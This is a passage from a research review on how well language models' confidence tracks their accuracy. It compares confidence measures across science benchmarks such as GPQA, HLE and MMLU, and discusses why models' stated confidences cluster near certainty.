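| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.079 | 0.084 (geography) | 0.275 (popular culture) |

The difference is large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but tiny for Gemma. In an earlier version of the study, Gemma's lowest field was geography. Cacioli then found that his scoring program often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence, and after he corrected this, science moved to last place. Human checks found that about 18% of the answers the program still rejects are right, so the order of Gemma's fields could easily change again.

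Both of Cacioli's studies put science at or near the bottom, although they used different questions and models. Neither study separates the sciences, and the trivia study has no mathematics category. The trivia study also tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the much larger models that now score highest on HLE.

### Conflicting results for medicine and mathematics

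Other studies found a different order. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared several ways of measuring a reasoning model's confidence. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, nearly every method gave an almost flat calibration curve, which means accuracy hardly rose with confidence. Calibration was moderate on MATH, a set of competition problems, and better on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

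In that study, medicine did worse than mathematics. In Cacioli's MMLU study, medicine was part of the applied group, which did best. Someone using the studies to rank fields would draw opposite conclusions from them. The results don't strictly contradict each other, though, because the studies used different questions and different measures of confidence, and the applied group also includes law and accounting.

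In Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all of their 15 models were well calibrated in mathematics. The models also got most of the questions right, so their high confidence was usually justified. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception, with low accuracy and poor calibration. Good calibration on easy mathematics is compatible with the low AUROC in Cacioli's formal reasoning group.

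### Possible explanations

Differences in difficulty are the best-supported explanation for differences in calibration error between subjects, because models' confidence changes too little when questions get harder. Difficulty doesn't explain how Cacioli's six groups rank by AUROC, because mean accuracy and mean AUROC had a weak negative correlation across the groups and almost none within individual models.

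Another explanation is that a model can check a calculation but not a recalled fact. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* suggests a similar explanation for accuracy on GPQA. Many physics problems take several fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology seem to depend more on knowledge or on specialised steps such as breaking down a reaction. For this difference to affect calibration too, the model would have to notice when a calculation had gone wrong and lower its confidence.

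*Theoria* provides some evidence that physics answers are easier to check. Saldivar and Slivinski ran their checking system on 65 GPQA Diamond questions. It approved all seven answers in general physics and five of seven in high-energy physics, but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry. Across all subjects, 33 of the 34 approved answers were right, compared with 26 of the 31 it declined to approve, so such a check could help a model set its confidence. But a separate system did the checking, so the results don't show that a model's own stated confidence is better calibrated in physics.

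Cacioli proposes nearly the opposite for his MMLU results. A model may have a clearer internal signal of whether it knows a fact than of whether it has reasoned correctly, since plausible steps can still lead to a wrong answer. He presents this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' internal states. His prompt also didn't ask for reasoning before the answer, so many models may have had little chance to check their work. The low scores for mathematics might improve if the models had that chance.

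The trivia results don't fit Cacioli's explanation well, because those questions mostly ask for facts, yet confidence was least informative on the scientific ones. The sciences also don't divide neatly into calculation and recall. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, reviewed 144 of HLE's text-only physics questions with exact answers and removed 45 that didn't require several steps of physical reasoning. Some of these asked for details of little-known theories. None of these studies compared calculation and recall questions within the same science, which would test the explanation directly.

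Answer format could also create apparent differences between fields. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, reports higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on exact-answer ones. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on written answers and lowest on numerical answers. A field with many numerical questions would therefore tend to have lower accuracy, and more overconfidence if the models were equally confident across fields.

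This effect is probably small for physics on HLE. About 19% of the text-only physics questions are multiple choice, compared with 24% of the whole exam. Even if accuracy were 20 points higher on multiple-choice questions, the difference in format would lower the physics score by only about one point. Format can't explain the ranking on MMLU, because every question there has four options.

SciPredict comes closer to a fair comparison of the three sciences, since the same 15 models rated their confidence on the same scale in each. However, its main findings report accuracy by field but compare accuracy with confidence only for all fields combined. The models' confidence ratings barely tracked their accuracy overall, so the ratings were probably not very informative in any of the three sciences.

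Faulty reference answers may also affect some fields more than others. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of the 99 remaining physics questions (16%) had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. That is close to the HLE team's disagreement rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, but the physics figure has a margin of error of 7 points, and other audits give different rates. If 16% of the references were wrong in one field and 28% in another, a model with a true accuracy of 50% and equal confidence in both would have a mean gap between confidence and measured accuracy 6 points larger in the second. Zhai and colleagues measured how corrections changed calibration error, but only for all fields combined.

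Cacioli suggests repeating his comparison on a set such as GPQA, whose questions don't overlap with MMLU's. GPQA Diamond is too small for this, but MMLU-Pro would be practical. At 85% accuracy, a model would make about 110 mistakes in biology, 170 in chemistry and 195 in physics, enough to estimate an AUROC for each science.

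## Are token probabilities or repeated answers better measures than asking the model?

In tests on GPQA, the share of repeated answers that agree has usually predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence. The size of the advantage varies between models, though. Repeated answers also take several times as much compute, and they can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in early large models. They are less reliable in models trained as assistants, and after a long written derivation they mostly reflect the answer the derivation reached.

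### Four measures on one question

One GPQA sample question is about two short-lived quantum states, and the correct energy difference is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. Suppose this is option D and a model chooses it. The figures that follow are invented.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To find a *letter probability*, a researcher tells the model to reply with one letter and reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They might be 8% for A, 20% for B, 4% for C and 48% for D, with the other 20% spread over tokens such as "The". Dividing D's 48% by the letters' total of 80% gives a confidence of 60% in D.

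For the *"True" probability*, the researcher shows the model the question again with D as a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false. If "True" has a probability of 36% and "False" 54%, the confidence is 36/90, or 40%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each word, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use the probability of the "True" option without dividing by the total.

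*Answer consistency* is the share of repeated attempts that give the most common answer. The researcher asks the same question ten times, with a setting that lets the replies vary, and the model reasons afresh each time. If eight attempts end in D and two in B, consistency is 80%. The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, and it might write 95%.

| Measure | Confidence in D | What it is a probability of |
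|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 60% | The next token is "D" |
| "True" probability | 40% | The next token is "True", after D appears as the proposed answer |
| Answer consistency | 80% | Another attempt ends in D |
| Stated confidence | 95% | D is correct |

A user who checked every answer below 70% would check this one under the first two measures and accept it under the other two. Only the stated figure is a claim about whether the answer is right, but it is also text the model writes, and it need not match the other three. Those three describe what the model is likely to write, so they can serve as measures of confidence only if right answers have higher values than wrong ones.

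The letter probability requires no output beyond the answer. The "True" probability requires one more short reply, and stated confidence requires a few more words. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computation as one, so measuring consistency on HLE would require 25,000 replies instead of 2,500. Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate. If 80% of a model's attempts end in D in the long run, the standard error with ten attempts is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 13 percentage points.

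Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, so the first two measures can't be used with them. Consistency and stated confidence work with any model. OpenAI did provide token probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, so both appear in the studies below.

### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

If a model answers at once, repeated sampling only estimates the letter probability, at much greater cost. The two measures separate when the model reasons first. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as conditional on both the question and the reasoning already written. Call one possible derivation *r*. The chance that an attempt ends in D is then an average over all the derivations the model might write:

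P(D | question) = Σᵣ P(*r* | question) × P(D | question, *r*).

Suppose 80% of a model's derivations lead to D and 20% lead to B, and the model assigns 99% probability to whichever answer it reaches. Averaged over all derivations, the probability of D is about 79%, which is what repeated attempts estimate. But in a single reply, the probability of the answer letter is 99%, whether that reply concludes D or B.

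Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured this effect by asking seven models the MMLU questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the letter probability for every model, and more on wrong answers than on right ones. ECE rose for five of the seven models, from 11 to 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, ECE rose for all seven. Accuracy on those questions was the same both ways, so the increase came only from the change in confidence.

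In one example, the model had to pick which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly described all four as symptoms, but it still chose the correct answer, with a probability about 10 points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, a coherent but mistaken derivation ended in a wrong letter at 94%. Correct derivations usually gave more than 99%, so the probability of the answer letter still carried a little information.

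Length alone doesn't explain the rise. In tests on models that read images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence. The final answer's probability was higher the more often that answer had already appeared in the reasoning, which suggests the model was largely completing its own text.

Some researchers use the token probabilities of the whole derivation instead of the probability of the final answer letter, and discard derivations with low probabilities. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, in the derivations it studied, much of what this filtering detects is length.

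Token probabilities are also harder to use on questions without options, because the answer may be several tokens long and its probability depends heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four question sets and changed only the text in front of each answer. The average token probability was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence in the same answers. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure had the higher AUROC. A claim that token probabilities beat stated confidence on short-answer questions therefore means little without the exact prompt.

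### Base models and human feedback

The case for token probabilities goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic's base models. These models had learned to predict text but had not been trained as assistants. When the prompt listed lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave each letter were well calibrated on MMLU and many other multiple-choice tests. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

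*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported a similar result on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Pretraining encourages base models to be well calibrated. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected penalty by matching the true frequencies. Training on human feedback instead rewards replies that people prefer, and a model can score higher by concentrating probability on the most rewarded reply than by spreading it over several.

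Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained on human feedback, and their letter probabilities looked very badly calibrated. A single adjustment largely repaired them on three question sets. It changes each option's probability *pᵢ* to

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*),

where *T* is called the temperature. At the value they used, 2.5, a model that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others ends up with 68% and about 11% each. Its first choice stays the same. The training had therefore mostly stretched the scale and left much of the underlying information intact, though Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

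Later work suggests that calibration depends on the type of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base version of Mistral 7B with one that had also learned from example replies and one with further training on preferences between replies. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. Learning from example replies uses the same kind of penalty as base training, which may explain why it did less harm. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base model to the wording of a question.

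The "True" probability also comes from Kadavath and colleagues, and it was weaker from the start. It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the question helped it separate right answers from wrong ones. Recent comparisons on GPQA mostly omit these additions, which may partly explain the measure's poor results there.

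### A comparison on 50 GPQA questions

In July 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three of the measures on GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 GPQA questions. It counted the model as right if its most common answer was right. Rank correlation shows how strongly higher confidence went with being correct, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. To test how useful each measure is for deciding which answers to keep, the study ranked the answers by confidence, calculated the error rate of the answers kept at every possible cut-off, and averaged those rates.

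| Measure | Questions covered | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average error among kept answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 44% | 30 points |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 30% | 32 points |
| "True" probability | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 41% | 39 points |
| Combination of rankings | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 37% | 13 points |

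Consistency had the highest correlation, stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to keep, and the combination had the lowest ECE. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and those for stated confidence and the "True" probability include zero. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.31 from one of 0.21 would take about 770 questions per measure if each measure were tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same questions requires fewer, but 50 is still far too few.

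The result for stated confidence is especially doubtful because the software could read a figure for only 39 of the 50 questions. If the model got half of the 50 right, roughly as it did in the study's larger tests, and all 11 missing cases were wrong, keeping answers at random would give an average error of 50% on the full set but 36% on the 39. In this extreme case, the missing answers alone would create a 14-point difference, as large as stated confidence's whole advantage over consistency. Stated confidence also took more computation than asking once, because each figure was an average of ten ratings.

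The combination's low ECE may also be partly luck. It averages rankings scaled from 0 to 1, so its mean is about 50% regardless of the model's accuracy. That suits a model that gets about half the questions right, but would be badly underconfident for one that gets 95% right. It isn't clear that the combination ordered the answers better than consistency did alone. Its average error among kept answers was 7 points lower, but its rank correlation was almost the same.

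Another way to combine measures is to read the token probabilities of the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues have the model begin its confidence with "0." and take the probability of each next digit. If 9 has a probability of 60%, 8 has 30% and 5 has 10%, weighting the midpoint of each digit's range by its probability gives 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.1 × 55, or 88%. Most models state only a few round values, so this could separate answers that would otherwise have the same stated confidence.

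### When repeated attempts agree on a mistake

The same July 2026 study has much more evidence on consistency alone. Fifty-three people on a graduate course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family on overlapping sets of questions, with 50 attempts at each. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | ECE | Wrong when at least 80% of attempts agreed |
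|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 36 points | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 22 points | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 41 points | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer more often than mini did but was no more accurate, so agreement among its answers was less useful. On 28% of its questions, every person who ran it got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement. More attempts would not have exposed those mistakes. The study suggests that training on human feedback may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probabilities on single answers, but it didn't test this.

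Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain letters. When the researchers shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions. Both mini and GPT-4.1 chose the letter D about 15% of the time, regardless of the option beside it. Anyone measuring consistency on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between attempts and count agreement on their content, so that a preference for a letter counts as disagreement.

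Asking different models might seem a better check, but their mistakes overlap too. The study compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each Claude model agreed with GPT-4.1 on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions. Haiku and Sonnet each shared ten wrong answers with GPT-4.1, so at least a third of the answers they agreed on were wrong. For Opus, the proportion was between a fifth and just over a quarter. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time, so its answers were still more likely to be right when a Claude model agreed with them.

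All four models got the same six questions wrong, and on at least one of these they all gave the same answer. Faulty reference answers could explain some of these cases. The Claude results also need caution because Opus 4.7 got only 58% of its 48 questions right, far below the 90% that Vals AI measured on GPQA Diamond. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Either the selected questions were unusually hard or the set-up kept the model from performing at its normal level.

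### Reasoning models on science questions

Yang and colleagues tested open models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, including some trained to reason at length. For stated confidence, they showed each model its full response and asked for a score from 0 to 100. For consistency, they counted how many of ten attempts matched the first. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | "True" probability | Answer consistency | Always stating own accuracy |
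|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 67.7% | 0.319 | 0.381 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 74.2% | 0.127 | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 81.3% | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.152 |

Consistency beat the constant in the last column for all three models. The "True" probability did so only for gpt-oss-20b, and it had the worst score of the three measures every time. Stated confidence was best for gpt-oss-20b but very poor for Qwen3-32B, whose ECE of 32 points is almost what it would have had if it had been certain of every answer. (Qwen3-8B is missing because its published "True" figures duplicate those for stated confidence, evidently by mistake.)

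In the GPQA results, consistency had a lower Brier score than stated confidence for nine of the 12 model versions, which include versions with and without extended reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that on questions both models in a pair got wrong, stated confidence and the "True" probability were often close to 100%, while consistency was less extreme.

The choice of measure also affects whether more reasoning seems to improve a model's judgement of its answers. With consistency, gpt-oss-120b scored 15% better than the constant at low reasoning effort and 28% better at high effort. With stated confidence, its advantage fell from 23% to 5%. The opposite happened with gpt-oss-20b, whose advantage fell from 25% to 18% with consistency and rose from 1% to 34% with stated confidence. With 198 questions, some of these changes may be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that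 reasoning generally improves self-judgement.

Yang and colleagues also adjust for accuracy by giving a stronger model's wrong answers more weight until its accuracy matches a weaker model's, then comparing calibration again. On stated confidence, gpt-oss-120b had an ECE of about 11 points at both effort levels before the adjustment. Afterwards, its ECE at high effort was 26 points. However, part of this apparent overconfidence comes from the adjustment itself, which penalises the more accurate model. A model that always stated 81.3% confidence and got 81.3% of answers right would be perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 64.6% accuracy it would have an error of almost 17 points.

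On easier science questions, no token-based measure is best for every model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared the "True" probability with the average probability of the answer's tokens on ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level questions. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the "True" probability had the lower ECE, at 32 points against 38, though both are poor. For Qwen-7B, the token average had the lower ECE, at 17 points against 25.

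The evidence for consistency is broader outside science. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that consistency was the best measure on general factual questions among those that need no extra training. They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 20 attempts per question. The models that lead HLE are much larger than all of these, and their letter and "True" probabilities are often unavailable for comparison.

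### Choosing a measure

Stated confidence is the right measure for judging the information users get from a model, because it is the figure they see. It is also the only one comparable with published HLE results. The probability of an answer letter or the consistency of repeated answers might reveal uncertainty, but users wouldn't see it in the reply.

Consistency across repeated answers is the best-supported way to decide which answers a specialist should check, if running the model several times per question is practical. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, stopping once the attempts agreed cut the average number of attempts from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. If only one attempt is practical, the model's stated confidence may be enough, but it should first be tested on a sample of marked answers from the same model, since it worked well for gpt-oss-20b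 and badly for Qwen3-32B.

The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters suit large multiple-choice tests of open models that answer without reasoning. Base models may need no correction, but assistants will probably need a temperature adjustment fitted to answers already marked right or wrong.

Unlike the letter probability, the "True" probability can assess an answer from any source. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort a smaller model's answers into right and wrong more easily than a larger model's, so the measure may suit a strong model checking a weaker one's answers.

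## Why do stated confidences cluster near certainty?

No single cause explains the clustering. Most training rewards right answers and gives nothing for admitting doubt, and the reward models that guide later training give higher scores to responses with high confidence figures. Researchers have found information inside small models about which answers are wrong, but it barely affects the confidence those models state. Most of the causal experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, mathematics or short logic stories, so it is uncertain how far they explain overconfidence on HLE.

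The pattern is most extreme in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The paper reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters generally state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions.

Larger models can also state confidences that cluster near certainty. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B answer science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro without reasoning first. More than 98% of its confidence scores were exactly 100, though it got fewer than half the questions right. GPT-5.2 mostly gave scores of 90, 95 or 100 on MMLU. But o3's scores on HLE covered the whole scale, so clustering isn't inevitable.

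An explanation has to account for why models' stated confidences are high and why they are nearly as high on wrong answers as on right ones.

### Rewards for guessing

Suppose a model has an answer with a 20% chance of being right, and it can either give that answer or reply "I don't know". If an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, the guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. A penalty for wrong answers changes this:

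| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for the guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

In general, an exam can set a threshold *t* by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with a chance *q* of being right then scores, on average,

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

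which is positive only if *q* is above *t*. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech propose in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that exams should use this rule and state the threshold in their instructions. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and HLE. Their argument is that developers optimise models for exams like these, so the models learn to guess.

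OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it would score lower if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost 0.05.

Training that rewards only a correct final answer explains why a model answers when it should decline. But a right answer earns the same reward at 20% stated confidence as at 95%, so the model has no reason to report either doubt or certainty. Such training can explain why overconfidence persists, but not why stated confidences are high to begin with.

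Training can change a model's stated confidence if the reward depends on it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer at confidence *p* and −*p*² for a wrong one. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.4*p* − *p*², which is 0.04 at 20% confidence and −0.52 at 95%. The training cut ECE on factual questions from 38 to 5 points, with no loss of accuracy, but it may have done so without removing the original cause of the miscalibration.

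Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame a more basic feature of training, which is that it scores each response separately, while many faults are visible only when several responses are compared. They argue that confident errors are one result, but they don't test this. The result from Guo and colleagues suggests that the claim is too strong for calibration, because their reward also scores one response at a time.

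### A preference for confident responses

Many assistants learn from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that compared two versions of the same response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. Every reward model tested was biased towards the high-confidence version, some more strongly than others. Since the versions differed only in the confidence score, the score must have caused the bias. An assistant trained to earn high rewards from such a model would learn to state higher confidence, which would explain why stated confidences are high.

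The evidence that this happened to finished assistants is weaker. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also compares confidence before and after training on human feedback, and reports consistent overconfidence afterwards on five question sets, including SciQ, which has fairly easy science questions. But that training changes much more than confidence. For example, it also damaged the calibration of token probabilities in the models Kadavath and colleagues tested. The test also doesn't show that reward models learned their preference from human raters. This is plausible, though, since Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them spot mistakes.

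Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give average stated confidence for base models and for the assistants made from them:

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19–52% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–67% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 34–65% | 63% |

Turning a base model into an assistant often raises its stated confidence, but not always. Confidence is much higher in the Llama and Qwen assistants than in their base versions, but the Mistral assistant is within its base version's range. The ranges for the base versions cover several question sets and two series of runs. The comparison can't show which part of the training raised confidence.

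### Information that does not reach the stated figure

Each layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can fit a *probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts something about the answer, such as whether it is right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to its stated confidence. They used the three model families in the table and four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct attempts, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

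The probe for accuracy and the probe for confidence pointed in almost perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04, where 0 is a right angle. Because a single probe can miss information that another direction carries, Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected by chance. The model therefore seems to use little of the information that predicts its accuracy when it states its confidence.

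These findings are correlations, so the researchers also steered the model, changing its activations while it stated its confidence. Pushing the base Llama model's activations along a confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 18%. This direction therefore helps determine the confidence the model states.

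They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push on each mathematics problem. ECE fell from 15 to 4 points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. The activations evidently contained enough information to produce a much better confidence estimate. But the researchers had fitted the probe to answers already graded for correctness, and a model doesn't have those grades when it states its confidence.

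Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.55, while probes reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

On harder questions, models may have less internal information about correctness that their outputs don't already show. Kumaran fitted a correctness probe to Gemma 4 31B on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.66. Combining the model's stated confidence with its letter probabilities did about as well, so the probe added almost nothing to what the outputs already showed. If the same is true of HLE, getting a model to report its internal information more faithfully would help only a little.

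### Components that raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on MMLU and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. For each confident wrong answer, they replaced the answer in the conversation with the right one and asked the model for its confidence again. They then studied the cases where confidence fell sharply.

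Comparing the two versions of each case identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. The most important components were largely the same across the three question sets. On the two factual sets, cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' internal bias toward high confidence figures over low ones.

The researchers also adjusted the ten most important components while the models stated their confidence, then measured ECE on the full question sets:

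| Model and question set | ECE before | ECE after the best adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 57 points | 2 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 49 points | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 65 points | 7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 17 points | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 28 points | 19 points |

These components therefore cause a large part of the overconfidence in these models, at least on PopQA. But adjusting them doesn't necessarily improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, the adjustment with the lowest ECE (1.8 points) had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder one had an ECE of 6.3 points but a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger adjustment brought average confidence closer to accuracy but almost certainly lost some discrimination.

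Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found evidence that certainty is the default in another small model, Qwen3-4B. In one of their 450 short stories, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The right reply is that it might be. On stories like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

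The researchers identified 20 internal features that produce expressions of doubt. When they suppressed these features, the share of correctly doubtful replies fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing 20 features linked to certainty had no effect, which suggests that the model sounds certain unless something specific prevents it.

Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of the 34 wordings tested and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only one of 241 overconfident scores. In those 241 cases the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 95%, which made the score hard for the features to change. A model can therefore express doubt in words while its numerical score stays at the maximum. However, the scores are ambiguous because the prompt did not ask for an answer first, so a 5 could have meant that the model was certain the story left the question open.

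### The model's own answer as evidence

On HLE, a model writes its explanation and answer before its confidence. The explanation may then raise the stated confidence by serving as evidence that the answer is right.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its stated confidence, mainly on trivia questions. The model forms an internal assessment at the first token after its answer, before it has to state a figure. Replacing the activations at that token with those from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, and using those from a high-confidence question raised it, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

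Researchers also blocked information from reaching the position where the model writes its confidence. Blocking direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated confidences, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the token after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore mostly reuses an assessment of its finished answer instead of examining the question again. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations after the answer, so the assessment isn't simply a copy of those probabilities.

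A model that assesses its finished answer could favour that answer because it produced it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing Qwen2.5 3B's wrong answers with several alternatives. For example, when the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they replaced this with the correct "politician", the wrong but plausible "priest" or the absurd "board game". Across the cases tested, correct, plausible and absurd replacements lowered the model's internal preference for high confidence by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 units), so the model favoured its own answer even when the alternative was correct.

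This evidence comes from an intervention, but the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, through a different set of components. The model also probably found its own answer the most plausible from the start, which could explain the result even if committing to that answer had no effect. Finally, the answers were short and factual, with no written argument.

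Miao and Ungar report what they call reasoning contamination. When a prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for both confidence and a solution, the directions opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. However, a written argument can't have caused the reversal, because the prompt asked for confidence before the solution and the researchers recorded the activations before the model had written anything.

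The closest test of written reasoning is the earlier one by Fu and colleagues, where step-by-step reasoning raised letter probabilities more for wrong answers than for right ones. That test used MMLU and didn't measure stated confidence. None of these studies ran the more direct test of asking a model to rate the same answer with and without its argument.

### Tests on expert-level questions

The interventions that support these explanations used simpler questions than those in GPQA or HLE:

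| Explanation | What researchers changed | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards only right answers | The training reward | Factual questions |
| Reward models prefer confidence | The score attached to a response | Responses rated by reward models |
| Internal information does not reach the figure | Activations and components | Trivia, mathematics, MMLU and logic stories |
| The model treats its own answer as evidence | The answer, or activations after it | Mostly trivia |

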